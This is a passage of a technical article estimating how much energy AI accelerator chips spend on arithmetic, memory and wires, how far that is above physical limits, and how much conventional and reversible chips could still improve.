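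The A100 has three levels of memory. Each core has its own small shared memory, all cores use a larger L2 cache, and stacks of DRAM called high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the processor. An FP16 number takes up two bytes.

| Step on an A100 | Energy per byte | Energy per FP16 number | Compared with one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One FP16 operation in the matrix unit | | 0.70 pJ | 1 |
| Read from the core's shared memory | 12.7 pJ | 25 pJ | 36 times |
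| Read from the L2 cache | 37.7 pJ | 75 pJ | 108 times |
| Send to another GPU | 64 pJ | 128 pJ | 183 times |
| Read from HBM | 104.9 pJ | 210 pJ | 300 times |

How much these prices matter depends on how often the chip reuses each number after fetching it. Verhelst, Benini and Verma (2025), in *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?*, give the formula:

energy per operation = E_op + sum over memory levels of (E_level ÷ A_level)

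A chip uses as much energy moving data at one level of memory as it does on arithmetic when A_level = E_level ÷ E_op. Here A_level is the number of operations the chip performs for each byte it moves at that level, E_level is the energy per byte moved, and E_op is the energy per operation. For the A100's HBM, the two are equal at 104.9 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 150 operations per byte.

Generating text for a single user is far below that point. For each new token, the model reads every weight from HBM and uses it once, in one multiplication and one addition. If each weight passes through the L2 cache and the shared memory once on its way, the energy per weight is:

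1.4 (arithmetic) + 25 + 75 + 210 ≈ 312 pJ

Arithmetic accounts for 0.4% of this and HBM for 67%. The estimate leaves out the stored record of the conversation, which the model must also read.

Operators therefore process many users' requests together, so that each weight read from memory serves all of them. With 64 users, the energy for moving each weight falls from 311 to about 4.9 pJ per user, while the arithmetic stays at 1.4 pJ, so moving data still takes 78% of the total. Small groups of requests also waste energy because the A100's matrix unit works on blocks of a fixed width and fills any unused space with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found that the unit could perform up to 64 times as many operations as the task needed, and that this padding took up to 20.5% of the energy above idle.

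The number of operations is therefore a poor guide to energy, and so is running time. Among A100 runs that took the same time to within 10%, Karfakis and colleagues found that energy use differed by a factor of up to 6.6.

### When the arithmetic is busiest

Multiplying very large matrices, as in training, reuses each number many times, which makes it the best case for arithmetic. Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, give 0.52 pJ for an FP16 operation in the H100's matrix unit and 11.68 pJ for each bit from HBM. At peak speed the arithmetic would draw:

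989 × 10¹² × 0.52 × 10⁻¹² ≈ 514 W

The H100's memory can deliver 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second, which would take another 313 watts. Arithmetic and memory together would then use 827 watts, 62% of it for arithmetic. That is above the chip's 700-watt limit even before counting the caches, so by these figures an H100 can't run both at full speed at once.

Much of the energy counted as arithmetic goes into moving data over short distances. Ho and colleagues put the FP16 calculation at about 0.15 pJ, under a third of the 0.52 pJ for the whole unit. Mamaluy and colleagues cite estimates that wires account for up to half of the energy a digital chip dissipates. If half of the 514 watts goes into wires, moving data takes about 570 of the 827 watts, or 69%.

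The cost of a wire follows from its capacitance, which Ho and colleagues give as about 2 picofarads per centimeter. A wire one millimeter long therefore has 0.2 picofarads. For a random bit the average loss is ¼CV²:

¼ × 0.2 × 10⁻¹² × 0.7² ≈ 25 fJ

Moving the 16 bits of an FP16 number one millimeter takes 0.39 pJ, about three-quarters as much energy as an operation on the number. Moving them 28 millimeters, roughly the width of an H100, takes 11 pJ, as much as 21 operations. Ho and colleagues' figure of 600 fJ to send one bit across a chip gives a similar total, 9.6 pJ for 16 bits.

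The largest part of a chip's energy therefore goes into moving bits, which has no minimum under Landauer's bound.

### Memory chips and links

Direct measurements support the high price of memory. Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, ran a program that read memory as fast as possible on three H200 GPUs, which use the same processor design as the H100 with faster memory. The memory drew 248 watts, about 35% of the GPU's 700-watt budget, while delivering 4.52 × 10¹² bytes per second:

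248 ÷ (4.52 × 10¹² × 8) ≈ 6.9 pJ per bit

This figure is lower than the 11.68 pJ that Vartziotis and colleagues use because it covers the memory stacks but leaves out most of the energy used to move data through the processor. Karfakis and colleagues split the A100's 13.1 pJ per bit into 4.6 pJ for the memory and 8.5 pJ for the processor's side. On that chip, handling the data after it arrives takes nearly two-thirds of the energy of a memory read.

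Olgun and colleagues also found that an older generation of HBM used 29.4% more power when the data flipped every signal on one set of internal wires than when the signals stayed steady. As with a logic gate, the heat depends on how often voltages change. For HBM4, the generation in Rubin, their model predicts about 6.7 pJ per bit at high speed. NVIDIA gives Rubin's memory speed as 19.2 × 10¹² bytes per second, so its memory would draw about 1 kilowatt at full speed, roughly half of the processor's reported power.

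Many articles use older, higher figures for memory access. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) traces one common set to measurements of 45-nanometer chips from around 2008, where reading 64 bits from off-chip memory took 1,300 to 2,600 pJ, or 20 to 41 pJ per bit. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) assumes 320 pJ to fetch an FP16 weight, also 20 pJ per bit, and adds 80 pJ for on-chip wires. Its total of 401 pJ per multiply-and-add, including 1.1 pJ for arithmetic, is a modeled figure for a chip that never reuses a weight. With the H100's coefficient, the fetch would take 187 pJ.

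On the A100, reading DRAM takes 8 times as much energy per byte as reading shared memory and 3 times as much as reading the L2 cache. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the common claim that reading DRAM takes about 100 times as much energy per byte as reading memory on the chip. That can be true of a small memory right next to the arithmetic units. Verhelst and colleagues use 0.1 pJ per byte for such a memory and 100 pJ for DRAM, a factor of 1,000. Reading a large cache takes more energy because its data has to cross much of the chip.

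The energy used by links between chips is the hardest to estimate. Karfakis and colleagues take 8 pJ per bit for the A100's links, which is within Ho and colleagues' range of 1 to 10. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) reports a much bigger energy penalty for moving data off a chip. In its tests, Cerebras's CS-3, a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, moved data 161 millimeters with 34,454 times less energy per byte than an H100 system.

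That ratio can't reflect the energy used by the links alone. By the wire formula above, 161 millimeters of wire takes about 32 pJ per byte. Multiplying by 34,454 gives over a microjoule per byte for the H100, about 17,000 times the 64 pJ in the table. The comparison may include the power of other hardware during a slow transfer. The paper's energy formula also divides power by time instead of multiplying them. Keeping data on one piece of silicon saves energy, but this test is weak evidence of how much.

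### Why published ratios conflict

Energy per operation can vary about a thousandfold on one chip, depending on the number format. NVIDIA lists Rubin at 33 × 10¹² operations per second in FP64, the 64-bit format used in scientific computing. If the chip drew 2.3 kilowatts in both formats, an FP64 operation would take 70 pJ and an FP4 operation 66 fJ. Mamaluy and colleagues estimate 10 to 100 pJ per operation for whole GPU systems, or 3.5 to 35 billion times the bound. That range fits high-precision arithmetic or work limited by memory, but it is far too high for an H100 multiplying large FP16 matrices.

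If the operation is left undefined, the stated energy floor can be higher than what chips already use. Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026) write in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* that CMOS is approaching a floor of about 100 fJ per operation, and cite Ho and colleagues among their sources. Rubin already uses only 50 to 70 fJ for an FP4 operation. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the practical floor for FP4 is 0.21 fJ, about 500 times lower than 100 fJ.

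Using kT rather than kT ln 2 as the unit causes smaller discrepancies. Frank and Edwards give the energy of an FP8 operation on the H100 as 253 fJ, or 52.6 million kT at 75 °C. Dividing by kT ln 2 would raise that multiple by 44%. The 253 fJ figure also appears to be wrong, since it matches a power of 1,000 watts, while the 700 watts they list would give 177 fJ. Both energies assume the sparse peak speed. At the dense peak speed, 700 watts gives 354 fJ, about 123 million times the bound at 300 K.

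The largest ratio, 5 × 10¹⁹, comes from Litowitz and colleagues, who compare the energy of a whole token with the minimum for a few bits. They estimate 1.8 J per token and a minimum of 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ J, which is 12 bits' worth. They also say that a token takes about 10¹² operations. The ratio therefore splits into two parts:

- Each operation uses 1.8 pJ, which is about 630 million times the bound for one bit.
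- The model performs 10¹² operations to produce 12 bits, or about 83 billion operations per bit.

Only the first part describes the hardware, and it is close to the 1.3 to 1.6 pJ for an H100 at realistic speeds. The second describes the size of the model, so a smaller model would reduce it on the same chip. The 12-bit figure is also approximate. Litowitz and colleagues call it a working estimate between the roughly 4 bits of information in a typical English token and the 16.6 bits needed to pick one from a vocabulary of 100,000.

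The table puts the ratios side by side. "Gate by gate" means the minimum if every gate discards random inputs.

| Energy compared | Value | Minimum used | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transistor, ½CV² at 64 aF and 0.7 V | 16 aJ | 1 bit | 5,500 |
| One logic gate with its wires and load, about 2030 | 0.2 fJ | 1 bit | 70,000 |
| Rubin, one FP4 operation at peak | 51 to 66 fJ | 30.5 bits, gate by gate | 590,000 to 750,000 |
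| Rubin, one FP4 operation at peak | 51 to 66 fJ | 1 bit | 18 to 23 million |
| H100, one FP16 operation at peak | 0.71 pJ | about 490 bits, gate by gate | 500,000 |
| H100, one FP16 operation at peak | 0.71 pJ | 16 bits, keeping only the product | 15 million |
| H100, one FP16 operation at peak | 0.71 pJ | 1 bit | 250 million |
| H100, one FP16 operation at half of peak speed | 1.4 pJ | 1 bit | 490 million |
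| A100, one FP16 operation, generating text for one user | 156 pJ | 1 bit | 54 billion |
| One token (Litowitz and colleagues) | 1.8 J | 12 bits | 5 × 10¹⁹ |

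## Estimating how much further conventional chips can improve

Rubin's FP4 operations use about 20 million times Landauer's bound for one bit, and conventional CMOS can close only a small part of that gap. Switching energy depends on voltage and capacitance, and neither can fall very far. The voltage has to be high enough for transistors to turn off properly, and a wire has nearly the same capacitance per centimeter whatever its size. Estimates of the remaining improvement range from about twofold to about a thousandfold.

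### Why transistors need about half a volt

A transistor that is off still has electrons waiting on one side of an energy barrier, and the gate voltage sets the barrier's height. Some electrons have enough thermal energy to get over it, which is the main source of leakage. Their number falls as e^(−E/kT), so cutting the current tenfold means raising the barrier by kT × ln 10. The gate can raise the barrier by no more than its own change in voltage. With e the charge of one electron, the best possible transistor at 300 K therefore needs:

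(kT/e) × ln 10 = 25.9 mV × 2.303 ≈ 60 mV

Engineers call a factor of ten a decade, so they write this limit as 60 millivolts per decade. The limit comes from the thermal energy of the electrons, so shrinking the transistor does not change it. At 350 K it rises to 69 millivolts per decade.

The chip industry plans around shared targets, which IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2024 Edition* (2024) sets for 15 years ahead. *How to Identify Suitable Gate Dielectrics for Transistors based on Two-Dimensional Semiconductors* (Knobloch, Smets and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the roadmap's figures for low-leakage transistors, with currents given per micrometer of channel width.

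| Target | 2025 | 2037 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage | 0.65 V | 0.60 V |
| Threshold voltage, where the transistor starts to conduct well | 0.281 V | 0.261 V |
| Gate voltage per decade of current | 67 mV | 65 mV |
| Current when off | 0.1 nA | 0.1 nA |
| Current when on | 602 µA | 587 µA |

The first 0.28 volts of the 2025 supply voltage keeps the off-current about 10,000 times smaller than the current at the threshold. The other 0.37 volts pushes enough current through the transistor to switch the next gate quickly. Ho and colleagues cite a similar split, with 0.2 volts to limit leakage and 0.3 volts to drive current.

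Lowering the supply and threshold voltages together keeps the transistor fast, but each 0.1-volt reduction multiplies the leakage by 10^(100/67) ≈ 31. The table gives the resulting leakage for 80 billion transistors, the number in an H100, using the roadmap's effective channel width of 126 nanometers.

| Supply | Threshold | Energy per switch | Total leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 V | 0.281 V | 100% | 0.7 W |
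| 0.55 V | 0.181 V | 72% | 17 W |
| 0.45 V | 0.081 V | 48% | 440 W |

Halving the switching energy this way costs more than half of the H100's whole 700-watt budget in leakage.

The designer could leave the threshold alone and accept a slow chip. At 0.245 volts, the 2025 transistor would pass about 1,300 times less current than at full voltage, so a gate would take about 500 times longer to switch and would leak for all of that time. Below the threshold, each further 60-millivolt reduction makes the gate roughly ten times slower, so the leakage per operation grows about tenfold while the switching energy falls by much less. Ho and colleagues cite calculations by Zhai and others in which a 16-by-16-bit multiplier uses the least total energy at around 0.2 volts.

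Richard Swanson and James Meindl derived the lowest voltage at which CMOS logic can work, which for an ideal transistor is 2 × (kT/e) × ln 2 ≈ 36 millivolts. (Ho and colleagues' paper gives the right result, but its formula omits the logarithm and would give 104 millivolts.) At 36 millivolts, a transistor conducts only four times as much when on as when off, and they judge that correcting the resulting errors would cancel the energy saving.

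### Transistors that turn off more sharply

Some experimental transistors avoid the 60-millivolt limit. In a tunneling transistor, electrons pass through the barrier by a quantum effect instead of climbing over it, so the current does not depend on the few electrons with high thermal energy. *Nanoscale Makes a Power Play*, in Communications of the ACM, describes one from MIT. The MIT paper's lead author, Yanjie Shao, hopes to combine a steep turn-on with high current in a very small area.

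The hard part is delivering high current. Knobloch and colleagues list a transistor with a ferroelectric layer in its gate that needs only 40 millivolts per decade, but it delivers about 1 microamp per micrometer at 2 volts. The roadmap's target is nearly 600 times that current at less than a third of the voltage.

A sharper turn-off would also save only a limited amount of energy. At 40 millivolts per decade, a transistor would need 0.17 volts instead of 0.28 for the same protection against leakage. If it still needed 0.37 volts to drive its current, the supply would fall from 0.65 to about 0.54 volts, cutting the switching energy by about a third. IEEE's *Beyond CMOS* (2023) still lists cutting the supply voltage without raising leakage among the difficult challenges for new channel materials.

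### Why wires don't get cheaper

A wire's capacitance per unit length depends on its proportions and on the insulator around it. For a round wire of radius a inside a grounded tube of radius b, it is:

C per meter = 2π × κ × 8.85 × 10⁻¹² ÷ ln(b/a)

The dielectric constant κ measures how much the insulator raises the capacitance compared with a vacuum, for which κ is 1. With κ = 3 and a tube 2.3 times as wide as the wire, the capacitance is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per meter, or 2 picofarads per centimeter. Shrinking the wire and the tube by the same factor doesn't change b/a, so the capacitance per centimeter stays the same. Real wires are rectangular and surrounded by other wires, but the same reasoning holds. Ho and colleagues found that the capacitance was around 2 picofarads per centimeter in all the industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022, with no fall projected in the 2022 edition for the next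 15 years.

Designers have a few ways to lower the wires' capacitance, each with a drawback. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signal. Spacing wires further apart makes the chip bigger, so signals have further to travel. Better insulators are often too brittle to survive manufacturing. Insulators are still improving, and *System-Technology Co-Evaluation of A7 CFET and A10 NSFET Technologies from Cell Parasitics* (2026) assumes that their dielectric constant, κ, in the lowest wiring layers will fall by about a fifth, from 2.95 to 2.375, between two future generations of chips. Replacing even the better of those insulators with a vacuum would reduce the capacitance by only another factor of 2.4.

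Jacob Cannell and several critics argued online about whether wires also have a physical floor on energy use. Cannell treated a wire as a chain of steps, each on the order of a nanometer, and argued that each step must dissipate energy near kT. His critics replied that moving a bit erases nothing and so has no minimum energy.

Ordinary wire capacitance explains where a figure near kT per nanometer comes from. One nanometer of wire has a capacitance of 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ farads, so ½CV² per nanometer is about 12 kT at 0.7 volts, 1 kT at 0.2 volts and 0.24 kT at 0.1 volts. The energy depends on the voltage, and 1 kT is not a threshold. Only the signal on the whole wire must stand out from thermal noise. A one-millimeter wire with a signal of only 10 millivolts holds about 2,400 kT, which is ample for this, even though it is only 0.0024 kT per nanometer. An ordinary gate can't read 10 millivolts, so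 the far end needs an amplifier, but the amplifier's energy doesn't grow with the wire's length. The critics are therefore right that no law sets a floor per nanometer, though Cannell is right that present wires dissipate all the energy put into them. He accepted that his claim covers only conventional, irreversible computers.

### The model of Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu

Ho and colleagues combined these limits into one formula for the energy of an FP4 operation:

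E = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per length × wire length × wires × V²)

The first term covers transistors and the second covers wires. The wire term uses the full CV² because it includes both charging and discharging. The formula omits leakage because modern transistors with a three-dimensional gate leak very little. At 2 × 10⁻¹³ amps each, 80 billion of them would waste about 0.01 watts.

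The table gives a range for each quantity. The middle column is the geometric mean of the low and high values, which is the square root of their product.

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Transistor switches per operation | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per meter | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F |
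| Wire length per switch | 12.5 nm | 49 nm | 190 nm |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.245 V | 0.6 V |

The energy per switch ranges from 7 to 240 kT and comes from earlier studies of how much a reliable irreversible switch must dissipate, so the paper's misprint of 4 × 10⁻²¹ J for kT ln 2 does not affect the result.

The number of switches starts from the 4-bit multiplier of the last section. Its AND gates need 6 transistors each, its full adders 28 and its half adders 12:

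16 × 6 + 8 × 28 + 4 × 12 = 368

The paper rounds this down to 300, because a circuit designed as a whole can save some transistors. If a tenth of them switch in each operation, that makes 30 switching transistors. The high value of 3,000 allows ten times as many transistors for control circuits and assumes that all of them switch. Such overhead seems realistic given the H100, which has about 148,000 transistors for each FP16 operation it completes per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve FP16 arithmetic, that third is about ten times the 4,800 transistors that a bare 16-bit multiplier would need.

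The paper estimates wire length from the H100's power, which implies about 240 nanometers of wire per switching transistor, or five times the spacing between neighboring gates. This assumes a 1-volt supply and that all of the power goes into wires. Assuming 0.7 volts and half of the power in wires gives nearly the same length. The high value for wire length is five times the 38-nanometer gate spacing projected in the roadmap for 2037. The low value is five times 2.5 nanometers, the width of the narrowest transistor that might be possible, according to the paper.

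The middle case can be worked out by hand:

1. Transistors: 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ × 300 ≈ 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ J.
2. One wire: 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ × 49 × 10⁻⁹ × 0.245² ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ J.
3. All the wires: 300 × 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J.
4. Total: about 1.07 × 10⁻¹⁶ J, or 9.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.

Ho and colleagues instead calculated the energy many times, each time drawing random values from all the ranges. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, about half the figure worked out by hand. The random draws give a higher energy because either term can come out large, and the larger one makes up most of the sum. The spread was 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five each way, so about two-thirds of the draws should lie between 9 × 10¹⁴ and 2.4 × 10¹⁶. The paper also reports a range of 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule for wires alone, but its own parameters give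 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹.

To compare this with the H100, which performs 1.4 × 10¹² FP16 operations per joule, the authors divided by 16:

4.7 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 16 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FP16 operations per joule

That is 207 times the H100's efficiency. Ho and colleagues gave the range as 50 to 1,000 times in a summary for Epoch AI.

### The headroom of a 2026 chip

Dividing by 16 assumes that energy grows with the square of the number of bits. The next table applies this rule to the H100 and Rubin, again taking Rubin's power as 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts.

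| Format | Floor by the square rule | H100 | Room left | Rubin | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 3.4 fJ | 710 fJ | 210 times | 450 to 580 fJ | 130 to 170 times |
| FP8 | 0.85 fJ | 350 fJ | 420 times | 100 to 130 fJ | 120 to 155 times |
| FP4 | 0.21 fJ | no FP4 hardware | | 51 to 66 fJ | 240 to 310 times |

Real chips don't follow the square rule, under which each chip would have the same room for improvement in every format. The H100's room for improvement doubles from FP16 to FP8, and Rubin's doubles from FP8 to FP4. From FP16 to FP4, Rubin's energy per operation falls by a factor of 8.75, instead of the 16 expected under the square rule. These ratios assume that a chip draws the same power in every format, which NVIDIA's public figures don't confirm.

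The rule fails mainly because a multiply-and-add also has to add. The multiplier shrinks with the square of the number of bits, but the running total stays long. A rough count of transistors, with 28 for each bit of the total, shows the effect:

- 4-bit: 368 for the multiplier + 24 × 28 for a 24-bit total = 1,040
- 16-bit: 16 × 368 for the multiplier + 32 × 28 for a 32-bit total = 6,784

The ratio is 6.5. If the true ratio at the limit were Rubin's 8.75, the FP16 floor would be 1.9 fJ, and the H100 could improve by a factor of 380 instead of 207. The square rule therefore changes the estimate by about a factor of two, well within the model's factor-of-five uncertainty.

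By Epoch AI's historical trend of 40% a year, an improvement of 130 to 310 times would take 14 to 17 years.

### Frank's estimate and the industry's own plans

Michael Frank, who worked on reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratories, expects much less improvement. In 2023, Frank and Edwards estimated that conventional CMOS was about a factor of ten from its limit at the gate level. The industry roadmap projected only a factor of two by 2037, and they thought about another factor of four might follow before thermal noise made transistors unreliable. They concluded that the remaining improvement was between 2 and 12 times, depending on how far the voltage can fall.

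The argument starts from the same energy barrier that sets the 60-millivolt limit. For a transistor to conduct r times better when on than when off, its gate must change each electron's energy by at least kT × ln r, which is 11.5 kT for r = 100,000. A transistor needs more than one electron to carry its current, and a whole logic signal takes 30 to 40 times as much energy as the channels alone. Frank (2022) calculated in *Continued Efficiency Scaling of General Digital Compute via Reversible Computing* that by 2037 switching would move only about 14 electrons in each sheet of silicon, and each conducting channel would hold about 80 kT.

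In an earlier forecast, *Nanocomputing Technology Requirements*, Frank (2005) expected transistors to reach about 5 aJ per switch, a tenth of the energy they used then, within 4 to 8 years, after which leakage would prevent further reductions. He and Edwards put the smallest gate energy of a 2022 process at about 5 aJ. If the two figures measure the same thing, transistors took 17 years to reach 5 aJ, and the roadmap still projects some improvement beyond it. Frank's 2005 slides also give a lower limit of about 100 kT, or 0.4 aJ, for reliability, which is 12 times below 5 aJ and close to his later tenfold estimate.

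In *Industry perspective* (*APL Electronic Devices*, 2025), Frank and Edwards repeat that public roadmaps offer only about a twofold improvement over the next dozen years. Frank now works at Vaire Computing, which is developing reversible chips, and the article presents that technology as the way forward, so he has a commercial reason to stress the limits of ordinary CMOS. But he published the same estimate while at Sandia, and the factor of two comes from the industry's own targets.

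Those targets can be checked. A gate works like a capacitor whose area is the channel's width times its length. Knobloch and colleagues list an effective insulator thickness of 1.0 nanometer in 2025 and 0.9 in 2037, expressed as an equivalent layer of silicon dioxide (κ = 3.9). For the 2025 transistor:

C = 3.9 × 8.85 × 10⁻¹² × (126 × 10⁻⁹ × 14 × 10⁻⁹) ÷ 10⁻⁹ ≈ 6.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ F

This 61 attofarads is close to the 64 that Mamaluy and colleagues simulated. At 0.65 volts, ½CV² is 12.9 aJ. The 2037 transistor, 100 nanometers wide and 12 nanometers long, has 46 attofarads and uses 8.3 aJ at 0.6 volts. Energy therefore falls by a factor of 1.55 in 12 years, and by a factor of 1.4 for the roadmap's high-performance transistors. Both are a little below Frank's factor of two. Hiramoto and Wakabayashi, in *Advanced Logic Transistor Innovation Towards "Beyond 2nm" Technology*, also report that gains in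 speed and energy have slowed, which they blame on physical limits and the unwanted capacitance and resistance around each transistor.

IBM (2026) sounded more optimistic in June, when it announced the first chip technology below 1 nanometer. The 0.7-nanometer label names a manufacturing generation and no longer measures any part of the transistor. The design stacks transistors to fit nearly 100 billion on a fingernail-sized chip. IBM projects up to 50% more performance or 70% greater energy efficiency than its 2-nanometer technology of 2021, with production possible in about five years. The Next Web (2026) notes that these projections come from research results and that a chip would not get both gains at once.

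A 70% efficiency gain, or a factor of 1.7, over the five years between IBM's two announcements is about 11% a year, far below the 40% trend for AI chips. IBM Research's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* estimates that an AI processor built this way could perform six times as many operations per second as today's. If the transistors were the only source of energy savings, it would draw about 3.5 times as much power.

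Stacking makes this problem worse, because the number of transistors per square centimeter rises much faster than their efficiency. Frank and Edwards calculated from the 2022 roadmap that running all the extra transistors at full speed in 2037 would take about eight times as much power per unit of area, like cooling a 5,600-watt GPU instead of a 700-watt one. To keep power per unit of area constant, a 3.18-gigahertz processor would have to slow to 440 megahertz.

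### Why the estimates differ

Frank and Edwards estimate a minimum of 0.2 fJ for one logic signal, while Ho and colleagues estimate 0.21 fJ for a whole FP4 operation, which involves hundreds of switches. These nearly equal figures therefore imply very different energies per switch.

The next table compares the middle values of Ho and colleagues' model with values that chip makers plan for or already use. The planned transistor is the one in the roadmap for 2037, run at 0.5 volts. That voltage is realistic, since SemiWiki reports that TSMC has tuned its 2-nanometer process for 0.5 to 0.6 volts. The wire length is five times a gate spacing of 36 nanometers, which Xi, Gaddemane and colleagues (2026) use in a design for the 2-angstrom generation in *Are gate-all-around 2D CFETs the optimal architecture for the A2 node*.

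| Quantity | Middle of the model | Planned values |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 0.17 aJ | 5.8 aJ |
| Switches and wires per operation | 300 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance | 0.63 pF/cm | 2 pF/cm |
| Wire length per switch | 49 nm | 180 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.245 V | 0.5 V |
| Energy per FP4 operation | 0.11 fJ | 4.4 fJ |
| Room left for Rubin | 480 to 610 times | 12 to 15 times |

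With planned values, the same formula gives an answer close to Frank's. The energy per operation rises 41-fold, with a factor of about 4 coming from the voltage and about 10 from the larger capacitances. If the draws in Ho and colleagues' simulation follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, only about 3% of them have an energy of 4.4 fJ or more.

Their middle case would need inventions that nobody has yet planned. Wire capacitance would have to fall by a factor of 3.2, more than a vacuum around the wires would achieve. Gates would have to be about 10 nanometers apart, but Xi and colleagues, at the Belgian research institute imec, found that the spacing can't go below 36 nanometers even with channels a few atoms thick, because the metal contacts take up the space. They also expect high contact resistance and stray capacitance to cancel much of the benefit of such thin materials.

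The middle case also has problems with errors and speed. A capacitor that switches abruptly needs about 217 kT to fail only once in 10²⁵ times. That is near the top of the model's range for a switch, while the middle value is 42 kT, or about 64 kT with the wire's charge included. The roadmap's transistors would also be hundreds of times slower at 0.245 volts, and the model does not account for speed. Frank and Edwards calculated that conventional gates at the same voltage would use one-sixth as much energy as the roadmap's 2037 gates, but they warned that lowering the voltage enough for the best throughput would leave the signals exposed to thermal noise.

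Frank's estimate is too low in a different way, because it covers only gates, and a chip can also improve by using fewer gates for each operation. Frank and Edwards compared two supercomputers, ASCI Red from 1997 and Frontier from 2022, and found that operations per joule rose about 42,000-fold. A factor of 200 came from better transistors and a factor of 208 from better system design. The H100 still switches roughly 900 transistors per FP4 operation, according to the square rule and assuming that a tenth of its transistors switch in each cycle. Reducing that to 300 would be a threefold gain, which transistor roadmaps don't include but the planned-values column already counts. Reducing it to 30 would raise Rubin's room for improvement from 12–15 times to more than 100 times.

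Neither estimate includes main memory. Olgun and colleagues predict that Rubin's memory will use 6.7 pJ per bit, so fetching one FP4 number would take about 27 pJ. That is as much energy as 6,000 operations at the planned-values floor, or 126,000 at Ho and colleagues' floor. When its memory and arithmetic both run at full speed, Rubin performs only about 900 operations per FP4 number fetched.

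## Avoiding erasure: reversible and adiabatic chips

The estimates of the practical floor assume that a gate turns ½CV² into heat every time it switches. A chip that returned the charge to its power supply could go below that floor. This requires the supply voltage to ramp up and down slowly. The logic must also keep enough information to undo each step, because the charge can only return along a path that depends on the data.

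### The heat of a slow ramp

Suppose a transistor with resistance R connects a wire with capacitance C to the supply. The designer raises the supply voltage steadily from zero to V over a time T instead of holding it at V.

1. The charge CV flows in over the time T, so the current is CV/T.
2. A current I produces heat at a rate of I²R, so the whole ramp produces (CV/T)² × R × T = (RC/T) × CV².
3. An ordinary gate loses ½CV², so the ramp loses only a fraction 2RC/T of that.

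RC is roughly the time the wire needs to follow a change in the supply. The formula is accurate when T is much longer than RC. When T is ten times RC, its result is about 11% too high.

Charging in steps shows why this works. If the voltage rises in ten equal steps, and the wire reaches each new voltage before the next step, each step loses ½C(V/10)², for a total of one-tenth of ½CV². A smooth ramp behaves like a long series of small steps.

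The roadmap's low-leakage transistor for 2025 gives realistic numbers. At its listed width it passes about 76 microamps when on, equivalent to a resistance of roughly 10 kilohms, and about 6 million times less current when off. With a load of 1 femtofarad and a swing of 0.7 volts, RC is 10 picoseconds and ½CV² is 245 aJ. A transistor that is off also leaks during the ramp, which adds V²T/R_off of heat, where T is the ramp's duration and R_off is the transistor's resistance when off.

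| Ramp time | Heat from the ramp | Heat from leakage | Saving over 245 aJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ns | 49 aJ | 0.001 aJ | 5 times |
| 1 ns | 4.9 aJ | 0.008 aJ | 50 times |
| 10 ns | 0.49 aJ | 0.08 aJ | 430 times |
| 25 ns | 0.2 aJ | 0.2 aJ | 610 times |
| 100 ns | 0.05 aJ | 0.8 aJ | 280 times |
| 1,000 ns | 0.005 aJ | 8.2 aJ | 30 times |

A one-nanosecond ramp releases about 1,200 kT, so Norton's minimum of about 3 kT for a reliable step is far too small to matter yet.

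### Why leakage limits the saving

The ramp loss falls as the ramp gets longer, while the leakage loss grows:

heat = CV² × (RC/T + T/(R_off C))

The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at T = √(RC × R_off C). The heat is then 2CV²/√r, where r = R_off/R is the transistor's on/off ratio. This is less than ½CV² by a factor of at most √r/4, or about 610 for a ratio of 6 million. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) gives the same square-root rule for adiabatic devices in general. It suggests raising the ratio with higher threshold voltages, thicker gate insulators, purer materials or lower temperatures.

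A working circuit does somewhat worse, because its transistors leak for the whole clock period and not just during one ramp. *Reversible Computing with Fast, Fully Static, Fully Adiabatic CMOS* (Frank, Brocato and colleagues, 2020) describes a design whose clock period lasts eight ramp times. Over one period, a wire that charges and discharges loses CV² × (2RC/T + 8T/(R_off C)), against CV² in an ordinary gate. The best saving falls to a factor of √r/8, or about 310, at a clock speed of only 10 megahertz. At 1 gigahertz, each ramp lasts 125 picoseconds and the saving is a factor of about 6. A design with four ramp times per period would save a factor of about 12 at that speed.

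This agrees with *Scaling up Reversible Logic with HKI Superconducting Inductors* (DeBenedictis, 2025), which estimates an energy saving in the logic of about 10 times at 1 gigahertz and 100 times or more at lower speeds, excluding the power supply. In 2022, Hannah Earley, then at the University of Cambridge, rigorously analyzed how efficient reversible computers could be and found that they must still emit some heat (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

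Halving the clock speed halves the ramp loss per operation. FirstPrinciples quotes Earley as saying that it cuts the energy by a factor of four, but that figure applies to power, since the chip also does half as many operations per second. Two chips at half speed therefore do the same work as one at full speed, using half the power.

### Gates that can be undone

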